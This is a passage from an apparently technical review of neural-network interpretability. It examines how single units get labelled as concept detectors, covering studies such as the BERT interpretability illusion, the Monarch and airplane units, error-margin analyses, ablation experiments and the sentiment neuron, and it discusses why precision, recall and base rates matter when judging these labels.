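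Similar shifts turn up with other labelling methods. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduces one whose descriptions of the most interpretable units fit the top 0.1% of pictures well, but random pictures from the top 1% and 5% show concepts only slightly related to the description. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because each of ImageNet's thousand classes makes up just 0.1% of its validation pictures. A perfect detector of one class would run out of pictures of that class after the top 0.1%, so the rest of its top 1% would have to show something else. The strength of the unit's response to those other pictures is what matters, and a ranking doesn't show it.

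*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has examples from a text classifier. A second network learned to rebuild the classifier's activations from a few active features, each of which is a direction in those activations. One feature responds most strongly to passages about nuclear weapons and more weakly to passages about international conflict in general. A reader who saw only the strongest passages would give it too narrow a name.

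Giving each activation range its own name is useful only if the concepts occupy different ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that most of the GPT-2 neurons it examined respond to different concepts at different typical activation levels, with limited overlap, although in some neurons the overlap is complete. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron's groups of concepts as overlapping across activation levels. Where concepts overlap, the size of the activation doesn't reveal which one is present, so the reader needs a list of the possible concepts rather than a name for each range.

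### The strongest responses depend on the data

Whether a response counts as strong depends on what else is in the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that this can be misleading in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treat each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

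Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 are questions about the meaning of a song. Among the question-answering passages, the top sentences open with a date and report an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, they describe a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set of sentences suggests an obvious name for the neuron, but the three names are unrelated.

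To see how general the effect was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were random.

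| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

A neuron's top sentences clearly have more in common than random ones do, but the pattern they share changes with the collection they come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They describe the sample as 25 neurons, but the counts for the four collections add up to 25, so the number seems to refer to sets of sentences. If so, the average comes from considerably fewer neurons.

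Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each collection contains only a narrow slice of English. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The researchers also compared the range of each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of collections, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. Someone who examined only the collection with the weaker activations would have named the neuron after responses that are moderate compared with the top ten in the other.

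The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near each other. A sentence at the far end of some direction tends to have its neighbours there too, so the top ten look alike even if the direction has no meaning. Consistent with this, the top sentences resembled a set of near neighbours more closely for directions that annotators found meaningful than for other directions. A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears there for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of the Quora questions fill 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

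The third explanation is that people see patterns too readily. The six annotators differed widely, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each neuron's whole range into fifths and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from the bottom fifth to the top. Within one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady change in all four collections, but these are better candidates for a lasting meaning than anything in a top-ten list.

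### Coherent pictures from random directions

Researchers had already seen coherent top examples for random directions in image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the pictures that most strongly activate single units with those that most strongly activate random directions, which are mixtures of units. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit's top pictures share a rounded lower stroke, while those of one random direction share a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs also looked as coherent for random directions as for units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding meaning. They judged the pictures by eye and report no counts or blind ratings, but the blind annotation of BERT later gave the same result.

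Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for image networks, since single units do stand out from random mixtures when the test is stricter. In the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched 80% fewer concepts than the units themselves. The two results are compatible because a viewer can quite easily find something in common among ten pictures, even for a random mixture, whereas a Network Dissection score depends on the whole dataset.

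Coherent top pictures are still very weak evidence that a unit is dedicated to a concept. If 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions show a pattern, finding a pattern in a neuron's pictures doesn't make it more likely that the neuron differs from a random direction. The pictures do show what the unit responds to most strongly in that dataset, and a name that describes only those responses may be correct. To support a stronger claim, a researcher should test random directions the same way and show that the unit does better.

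### Whether the weak responses can be ignored

Naming a unit only for its strongest responses makes sense if its weaker activations are mostly noise, or too small to affect the output. The unspecialized labels support this for the lowest range, which looks much like an untrained network, but not for the middle ranges, since nearly all of them have specific labels.

Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect on the output directly. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation picture (the loss is the measure of error that training reduces). They then ranked the pictures by how strongly they activate the unit and added up the sizes of the changes:

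| Pictures that activate the unit most | Share of its total effect, all layers | Share of its total effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

Almost all of a unit's effect therefore comes from pictures that labelling methods based on a few top examples leave out. But averaged over all layers, a picture in the top 100 has 7.6 times the effect of an average picture and about 17 times that of one in the bottom half. A name based on the strongest responses can help explain why the unit fires strongly, but it is a poor guide to what the unit contributes over a whole dataset.

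Even these figures don't show that the weak activations carry information. Oikarinen and Weng's measure is positive for a picture when the unit helps and negative when it hurts, but the totals ignore the sign, so noise that raises the loss on one picture and lowers it on the next would count as an effect on both.

La Rosa and colleagues masked one activation range at a time in their ResNet-18. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, and masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9%. They infer that the network uses the full range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) repeats the argument and adds that unspecialized activations matter less than the others. Both conclusions seem right, but the lower ranges presumably cover far more positions than the top 0.5%, so each strong activation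 still has a larger effect on the predictions. The masking also seems to have covered the whole layer at once. If so, it can't show whether the weak range of any particular unit matters.

For a single unit, the evidence has to cover both what the unit responds to weakly and how the network uses those weak activations. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* likewise requires both kinds of evidence before a unit counts as representing a concept. Researchers can test what the unit responds to weakly by finding a label for the weak activations on half of the pictures and checking whether it predicts weak activations on the other half better than a union of colours does.

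For the second, they can replace the unit's weak activations with their average and leave the strong ones alone. Unlike setting them to zero, this keeps the unit's typical level and removes only the variation that could carry information. If the weak activations are noise, the network should do no worse, either overall or on any particular kind of picture. For unit 136, the pictures to watch are those of dogs without snow. If the network recognises these less well after the change, but recognises other pictures with equally weak activations as well as before, the unit helps with dogs and "snow" is an incomplete name. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because other units may supply the same information about dogs.

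## Named units tested as detectors

A correctly named unit should work as a detector, firing on new pictures that show the named thing and not on others. Two groups published tests of this in 2020 and reached opposite conclusions. Bau and colleagues reported that a unit named "airplane" picks out airplanes in a set of pictures not used to train the network. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks trained to classify images don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers between the picture and the final answer.

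### The airplane unit

The airplane unit is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Five of these involve aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Pictures of these scenes don't always contain an airplane, and the training labels don't indicate which ones do. Network Dissection labelled the unit "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%.

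To check the name, Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which shares no pictures or classes with the network's training set. Two of ImageNet's thousand classes, "airliner" and "warplane", are airplanes. The test counts a picture as an airplane if the unit's peak activation, the highest value it reaches anywhere in the picture, is above 23.4. This rule has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

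Balanced accuracy averages the share of airplane pictures that the rule accepts (its recall) and the share of other pictures that it rejects, so both groups count equally however many pictures each contains. Guessing gives 50%. A balanced accuracy of 85.6% could come from a recall of 85.6% and a false-positive rate of 14.4%, or from a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 23.8%.

The result is good evidence that unit 150's name is informative. A unit that had only learned to recognise runways, for example, should have done worse on airliners in the air. Some of unit 150's apparent errors may be correct detections, because ImageNet also has classes for wings and aircraft carriers, whose pictures may well show airplanes. But unit 150 is one example, and we can't infer from its score how well the other named units in the layer would do.

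Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on a network that generates pictures of kitchens. One of its units matches windows, and a threshold on its peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished picture will have a large window. They also show kitchens with windows for which the unit stayed inactive. The unit acts before the picture exists, so "detector" would be an odd word for it.

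### The Monarch unit

Gale and colleagues examined unit 1199 in layer fc6 of AlexNet. This layer is fully connected, so the unit gives one number per picture instead of a map. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies.

Judging a unit by its top 60 pictures goes back to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Zhou and colleagues studied two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on objects and one on scenes. They showed online workers the 60 pictures, out of about 200,000, that activated each unit most strongly. A worker wrote down the pictures' common theme and marked those that didn't fit it. The share that fit was the unit's "precision". About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, the cut-off Zhou and colleagues used when they charted what kinds of concept the units respond to.

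The workers chose their words after seeing the pictures, so they could pick a theme loose enough to cover most of them. The count for the Monarch unit is stricter because the class was fixed in advance, and the unit still scores 98%. Luck can't explain that score, because the collection has only 1,241 Monarchs among 721,536 pictures, and 60 pictures drawn at random would contain about 0.1 Monarchs on average.

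But the 59 Monarchs at the top are fewer than 5% of all the Monarchs in the collection, and 5.8% of Monarchs leave the unit at zero. (Zhou and colleagues did go further than the top 60 in 2014. They also tested units on 8,220 fully annotated scenes, measuring precision and recall as the threshold varied, and judged that many units performed very well.)

### Why the same unit passes and fails

Suppose any activation above zero counts as firing. The Monarch unit then has a recall of 0.94. Take a false-positive rate of 0.12, and the rest is arithmetic:

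- The unit fires on 0.94 × 1,241, or about 1,167 Monarchs.
- It also fires on 0.12 × 720,295, or about 86,400 other pictures.
- Its balanced accuracy is (0.94 + 0.88)/2 = 0.91.
- Its precision is 1,167 out of about 87,600, or 1.3%.

By the measure that Bau and colleagues used, the Monarch unit does better than their airplane unit. Yet when it fires, the picture almost certainly doesn't show a Monarch. Different measures of selectivity give very different impressions of this one unit:

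| Measure | Monarch unit |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest pictures that show a Monarch | 98% |
| Share of all Monarchs that are among those 60 | 4.8% |
| Share of all Monarchs on which the unit fires (recall) | 94% |
| Share of other pictures on which it fires (false-positive rate) | 12% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% |
| Share of all firings that are on Monarchs (precision) | 1.3% |
| IoU, counting pictures instead of pixels | 1.3% |

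Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the unit's firings are false alarms. The arithmetic above gives 98.7%, with the unit firing on only about 12% of the non-butterfly pictures. To exceed 99%, it would have to fire on about 16% of them, so the published figure may rest on a slightly different threshold. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

A short formula connects the two kinds of measure. The odds of a thing are the number of pictures with it divided by the number without it, and

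odds after the unit fires = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

For the Monarch unit the ratio is 0.94/0.12, or about 8, so a firing raises the odds that a picture shows a Monarch from 1:580 to 1:74. The firing is evidence of a Monarch, but Monarchs are so rare in this collection that one is still unlikely. If half of the pictures showed Monarchs, the same unit with the same threshold would have a precision of 89%.

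The airplane unit has the same problem. If ImageNet's classes are equally large, airplanes make up 0.2% of the pictures. Several combinations of recall and false-positive rate give a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, with these results:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision when 0.2% of pictures show airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 0.2% | 42% |
| 75% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 85.6% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 23.8% | 0.8% |

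The unit would need a false-positive rate below about 0.14% for more than half of its firings to be on airplanes. This is possible only if the threshold of 23.4 excludes almost everything else, which can't be determined from balanced accuracy alone.

So Bau and colleagues can be right that a unit separates airplanes from other things even if most firings of such units are false alarms, as Gale and colleagues report.

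The causes of the false alarms also matter, because a unit with high balanced accuracy and low precision could be a noisy detector of the named thing or a good detector of something broader. An airport metal detector would get a good balanced accuracy as a "gun detector", because it goes off for nearly every gun and stays silent for most passengers without metal. But nearly all of its alarms are for keys and belts, so "metal" is the better name.

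Renaming the Monarch unit "butterfly", the obvious broader name, would raise its precision to about 9% at most. ImageNet's five other butterfly classes have at most 1,300 training pictures each, or 6,500 in all, so they would account for less than 8% of the unit's 86,400 false alarms even if it fired on every one. The unit must fire mostly on pictures that aren't of butterflies. Much of this firing is presumably weak, because almost none of these pictures reach the top 60.

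### Units named "bus"

Gale and colleagues also tested units that earlier work had named. The units labelled "bus" have IoU scores between 0.04 and 0.17, which is ordinary or good for Network Dissection. For each unit, they took the 100 pictures that activate it most strongly and counted how many belong to a bus class. A named unit should do best on these pictures, since the Monarch unit was nearly perfect at its highest activations.

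No bus unit reaches a precision of 0.6. The highest-scoring bus unit in another image network, the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, has an IoU of 0.11 and a precision of 0.00, meaning that none of the 100 pictures that activate it most strongly counts as a bus.

The two figures for this unit are compatible. Precision is never lower than IoU, so at least 11% of the unit's mask fell on buses in the pictures that Network Dissection used. Up to 89% fell on other things, which could easily include whatever activates the unit most strongly. A unit that responds to rows of large windows might get the name "bus" from street scenes but respond even more strongly to trains.

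The test has three weaknesses, all of which could make a unit look worse than it is:

- It uses whole-picture classes, while the name came from outlines drawn around buses. A unit that responds to a small bus in the corner of a street scene gets no credit if the picture's class is something else.
- The pictures come from a different dataset from the one that produced the name. As the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal showed, a change of pictures can change the best name for a unit.
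- Some buses have no label. Each ImageNet picture has a single class, so a picture filed under "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if there is a bus behind the light.

These could explain a good part of the shortfall for a unit with a precision of 0.5, but they are much less convincing for the GoogLeNet unit. All of its top 100 pictures would have to show unlabelled buses, while none of the pictures in ImageNet's bus categories, where the bus is usually large and central, activated the unit as strongly. It seems more likely that the unit responds best to something else. Looking through the 100 pictures would probably show which explanation is right.

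The change of dataset is also a weaker explanation for poor results than it seems, because the airplane unit did well despite the same change. It was named using scenes and tested on ImageNet's whole-picture classes.

But Gale and colleagues didn't test the best bus units available. Zhou and colleagues' longer account of Network Dissection mentions bus units in ResNet and DenseNet with an IoU above 0.25. Such a unit has a precision of at least 25% on the pixels of the naming dataset, so a precision of zero among its strongest pictures would be more surprising. The bus results show that the name "bus" can be badly wrong at scores Network Dissection accepts (its cut-off is 0.04), but they don't show that every bus unit is a poor detector.

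### Error margins for labels

A label could come with a warning of how often the unit fires on other things. One group has tried to supply this for a ResNet50V2 scene network whose 64 units they had earlier named with classes from Wikipedia. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) shows the need for such warnings by comparing three ways of naming those units. Under the rule from the group's 2023 paper, a label passes if at least 80% of the pictures found for it activate the unit. Labels from the Wikipedia classes passed for 20 units, labels written by GPT-4 for 27, and labels from CLIP-Dissect for 8.

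The rule measures only recall, so a unit that fired on every picture would pass under any name. Unit 43, the "central reservation" unit, fires almost that broadly. It also passes as "mountain", firing on 99% of the pictures found for that label and 89% of the others.

The follow-up study, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), measures how often a unit activates on pictures that don't contain the thing its label names. It reports this false-positive rate, which it calls an error margin, at four activation thresholds: above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's maximum. Dalal and colleagues first measured the rates on Google pictures, then checked them on 1,050 pictures from ADE20K. They found ADE20K's own annotations too incomplete for this purpose and paid online workers to add missing ones, which reduces the problem of unlabelled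 objects that affects the bus test.

In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for Google pictures and the second for ADE20K:

| Label (unit) | Labelled pictures that activate the unit at all | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% of maximum | Other pictures, above 60% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet (62) | 84% | 33% / 40% | 12% / 26% | 0.8% / 1.8% |
| Crosswalk (1) | 89% | 28% / 21% | 6.8% / 16% | 0.5% / 2.9% |
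| Central reservation (43) | 96% | 85% / 45% | 58% / 34% | 2.9% / 3.8% |
| Building and dome (0) | 90% | 78% / 26% | 45% / 5.9% | 2.6% / 0.0% |

These measurements are useful, but Dalal and colleagues misinterpret them. For "buffet" at the 20% threshold, they say that if the error margin holds, at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. But 12.4% is a false-positive rate, so the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 1% of the pictures showed one, 92% of the unit's detections would be wrong even if it fired on every buffet. The claim would be true only if at least 47% of the pictures showed buffets.

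The group made a similar slip in their 2023 paper. There, Dalal and colleagues write that unit 16 predicts mountains and bushes with relatively high certainty, since it fired on all 27 test pictures found for that label and on only 25% of the others. But there were nearly 700 others, so roughly 170 of them activated the unit, and only about one firing in seven was on a picture found for the label. (The true figure may be better, because some pictures found for labels such as "slope" probably show mountains too.)

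Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes a unit miss more true examples. The published error margins don't show how many more, since the tables give recall only for activations above zero. For the crosswalk unit, the 2023 paper gives enough data for an estimate. The unit's maximum activation was 10.90, and its median activation on 47 new crosswalk pictures was 4.13. A threshold of 40% of the maximum is 4.36, so fewer than half of the crosswalk pictures would pass it. At 60%, the false-positive rate on Google pictures is only 0.5%, but the unit would miss even more crosswalks.

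The check on ADE20K is weaker than it appears. Dalal and colleagues tested whether the false-positive rate was lower there than on Google pictures, for 33 labels at four thresholds. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 132 cases. They then pooled those 72 cases, tested them again, and took the p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ as confirmation that the margins also hold on ADE20K. Those cases were selected for having lower rates on ADE20K, so the second test adds almost no evidence. One of the margins they list as confirmed, for "central reservation" at the 60% threshold, is higher on ADE20K.

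The crosswalk unit also shows that a false-positive rate can change with the collection. It fires above 20% of its maximum on 6.8% of the other Google pictures and 16% of the other ADE20K pictures. This is probably because the Google pictures came from searches for the other labels, many of which name bathroom fittings and furniture, while ADE20K has more streets without crosswalks. In the 2023 paper, the pictures that wrongly activated this unit included some found for "fire hydrant" and "road and car". An error margin measured on pictures of bathrooms is little help in judging whether the unit can distinguish a crosswalk from an ordinary road.

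Combining units works better than relying on one. Several units in this network respond to skyscrapers, and the study counts how often they all fire together:

| Units that must all fire | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% |
| 22 and 54 | 97% | 47% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

Requiring all four reduces false alarms by three quarters and loses about a fifth of the skyscrapers. False alarms would fall further if the units erred independently. Units 22, 54 and 63 fire on 55%, 70% and 52% of other pictures, so if they were independent, all three would fire on about 20% of those pictures, but they do so on 29%. They seem to share some false alarms, perhaps for other tall or outdoor things.

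Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 69 concepts, using all 64 units together. On new pictures, the classifiers were right about whether the concept was present 92% of the time on average. Accuracy depends on the mix of pictures, so this figure can't be compared directly with those for single units. It does suggest that the layer holds a lot of information about these concepts, even though few of its units would be reliable alone.

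### What "detector" should require

In 2017, Bau and colleagues called a unit a "detector" if its IoU, which they called its accuracy, was above the cut-off. In this technical sense, the label is true by definition for any unit that scores high enough. But the word also suggests that the unit's firing shows the concept is present, and the cut-off is far too low to support that claim.

Gale and colleagues take the word "detector" literally and expect a high hit rate with few false alarms. A network's final output can meet this standard, even for things as rare as Monarchs are in ImageNet. The AlexNet-type network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in 2014 chooses the right class out of a thousand for 57.4% of pictures. Its errors are spread over all the classes, so on average it wrongly assigns any given class to only about 0.04% of the pictures outside that class. The Monarch unit's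 false-positive rate of 12% is nearly 300 times as high. The standard is therefore demanding but not absurd, and judging by the units Gale and colleagues tested, hidden units fall well short of it.

These units can still be useful to the network. A later layer receives thousands of values at once, so it can use a unit that multiplies the odds of a Monarch by eight if other units add evidence. *Network Dissection* found many units for the same concept, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane". With so many, it makes little sense to call any one of them "the airplane detector", and the network doesn't need one that works alone.

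A person who reads a single unit's label doesn't see the other 36 units. For them, "fires more readily on airplanes than on most other things" is a better description than "airplane detector", and a balanced accuracy of 85.6% supports nothing stronger. To go further, they need to know the threshold, the recall and the false-positive rate, and to judge how common airplanes are in the pictures they care about.

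Even those figures wouldn't show whether the network uses the unit to process images of airplanes, since hits and false alarms, like IoU, depend only on when a unit fires. A unit may affect how the network classifies airfields even if it fails as a detector, and it may have no effect even if it passes.

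## From what a unit responds to, to what it does

To find out whether a network uses a named unit, researchers have to change the unit and see what happens to the output. Bau and colleagues did this in the scene network that contains the airplane unit, and found that a few units can strongly affect the output.

### Four units and a ski resort

They set one unit in the last convolutional layer to zero, changed nothing else, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from the other 364. They didn't retrain the network, so later layers couldn't adjust. They repeated this for all 512 units and ranked them by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that scene. They ranked the units on training pictures but tested removing whole groups on validation pictures, so the group results don't just reflect luck in the ranking.

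For ski resorts, the four units that do the most damage detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski-resort figures are balanced accuracies, which understate the damage. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four units reduces that to about 28%, and removing twenty reduces it to about 7%. Other classes show a similar pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class leaves an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers accuracy by only 3.6 points.

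Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is not spurious and that each unit is important to a specific set of classes. The numbers are good evidence that each class depends on a few units, but weaker evidence that the units' names are right. They picked the units by how much damage removing them did and only then looked at the names, and a reader would probably have accepted "sky" or "fence" for a ski resort too. A stricter test would remove every unit named "snow" and check that the network gets worse at recognising snowy scenes but not others.

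The last column of the table hints at how such a test might go. If the classes are equally large, the ski resorts' own losses account for only about 0.15 points of the 0.7-point drop in overall accuracy, so nearly four fifths of the drop comes from other classes. Losses in classes such as ski slopes and mountain villages would support the names, while losses in kitchens would count against them.

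*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* is more sceptical. It cites a 2018 ablation study in which removing units lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case, and from this infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units from a ResNet would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. The ski-resort result makes that guess doubtful, because removing units together can do far more harm than removing them singly. But it doesn't refute the guess, since those twenty units had the largest effects and didn't share a name.

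### Selective units and important units

If a clear preference were a sign of importance, the units that respond most exclusively to one class should be the ones a network can least afford to lose. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They gave each unit a score for class selectivity,

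selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that fires on a single class scores 1. They then set each unit to zero and measured the change in the network's loss on test pictures.

Selectivity hardly predicted importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were also no more important than others in the ImageNet network.

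This finding need not contradict the ski-resort result, because the two studies measure importance differently. Morcos and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy over all classes. Removing the twenty units nearly abolishes the recognition of ski resorts but lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so those units would hardly matter by this measure. Removing a unit that serves many classes can do more damage overall, and such a unit is also less selective, which by itself lowers the correlation between selectivity and importance.

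A named unit doesn't have to be selective for a class. Snow appears in several kinds of scene, so a unit that detects snow well responds to all of them. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the best-fitting names are the ones important to many classes. Morcos and colleagues point out that they tested selectivity for classes, not features.

The index also ignores how strongly a unit fires. A unit with an average activation of 0.01 on horses and zero on everything else scores a perfect 1, although removing it would probably change very little. Some of the selective units that turned out not to matter may be like this. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts how well a unit distinguishes several classes, but it doesn't depend on the size of the activations either.

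Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity, and compared the resulting networks. Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. When they reduced it almost to zero, accuracy fell by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every case.

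A network can do well without selective units. If training discourages it from giving a class its own unit, it can store the same information in combinations of units. Its success therefore doesn't show that networks with selective units make no use of them. But a clean, exclusive response to one class is no reason to think that a unit matters.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known named unit in a language model is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model on tens of millions of Amazon reviews and found that one of its units predicted by itself whether a review was favourable.

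Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much depends on this unit. Like Radford and colleagues, they ran each review through the model, took the values of all its units after the last word, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the sentiment from those values. They did this with all the units, with all except the sentiment neuron, and with the sentiment neuron alone, on four collections of reviews:

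| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The last row supports the name, because one number per review is enough for 85% to 91% accuracy. The middle row shows that the classifier still works without that number. On the Treebank its accuracy is slightly higher, but the difference is too small to mean much. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. The model clearly holds plenty of information about sentiment outside this neuron.

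However, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to rely on other units. Bau and colleagues allowed no such adjustment. The sentiment neuron has a very large weight in the classifier that uses all the units, so deleting it without retraining would presumably do much more harm. Donnelly and Roegiest also measured the performance of this added classifier, not of the language model itself, although *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* cites their study as a case in which removing a seemingly meaningful neuron hardly affects the model's performance. Their result shows that other units also carry the sentiment information, but not whether the language model uses the neuron when it predicts text.

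A second experiment casts some doubt on the name itself. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank reduced the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference to accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to between 50% and 53%. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's value over the whole text instead of taking its final value, accuracy on the Treebank stayed at 89%. These figures are for all the units together, but if the sentiment neuron behaves like the rest, "sentiment of the last few words" describes its final value better than "sentiment of the review".

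Later work has intervened in language models directly. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of models, a single direction in the activations captures most of the information about sentiment and causally affects the models' answers. A direction can involve many units, so this result does not show that any single unit is indispensable.

### Edits that expose a role

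In the last layer before the output, the weights show part of what a unit does. The network scores each class by multiplying each unit's activation by its weight for that class and adding up the results, so an active unit raises the class's score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Mu and Andreas combined these weights with their longer formulas, which describe what makes each unit fire. Together, the formulas and weights suggest how to edit an input so that the network misclassifies it.

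Unit 39 of Mu and Andreas's language network, which compares two sentences, is a clear example. The unit fires roughly when the second sentence contains "nobody" (the full formula has an IoU of 0.465), and its weights are −0.117 for "follows", +0.047 for "contradicts" and −0.053 for "neutral" (neither). In one test pair, the first sentence describes three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second, "The ladies are cooking", follows from it. Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct label is now "neutral", since other people may be cooking too, but the network predicts "contradicts".

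"Nobody" would be a fair name for this unit, but it wouldn't tell a reader that the network treats the word as a sign of contradiction. The network learned this shortcut from its training data, where "nobody" is one of the two words most closely associated with the answer "contradiction".

Unit 15 fires when the second sentence mentions sitting, eating or sleeping. Its weights are −0.083 for "follows" and +0.086 for "contradicts", a difference of 0.169. In one pair, a person is walking through an airport and a woman sits in a lobby, and the unit's activation is 30.68. The unit therefore shifts the difference between the two scores by 0.169 × 30.68, or about 5.2. The network exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so this one unit multiplies the odds of "contradicts" against "follows" by nearly 180.

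For pictures, Mu and Andreas chose units that support a class for a questionable reason, and edited a photograph of another scene, or of the class itself, to exploit it. They tried each edited picture on the ResNet-18 whose units they had labelled and on three other scene networks:

| Original answer | Formula of the unit targeted | Answer of the ResNet-18 after the edit | Other networks that gave the same answer |
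|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | Grotto | 2 of 3 |
| Corridor | Martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain | Clean room | 0 of 3 |
| Street | Cradle OR bus OR fire escape | Fire escape | 1 of 3 |
| Forest path | Washer OR laundromat OR viaduct | Viaduct | 2 of 3 |

The first edit made the water blue. The one-word label for the unit involved, 483, would be "water", and anyone relying on that label would expect blue water to support "swimming hole" as well as any other water does. The second edit pasted an igloo into a corridor. The last two presumably added a cradle to a street and a washing machine to a forest path. If so, the final row is the most striking, because a unit that fires on washing machines helped lead the network to classify the image as a viaduct. "Washer" might fairly describe many of the pictures that activate this unit, but it doesn't indicate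 that the unit also supports "viaduct".

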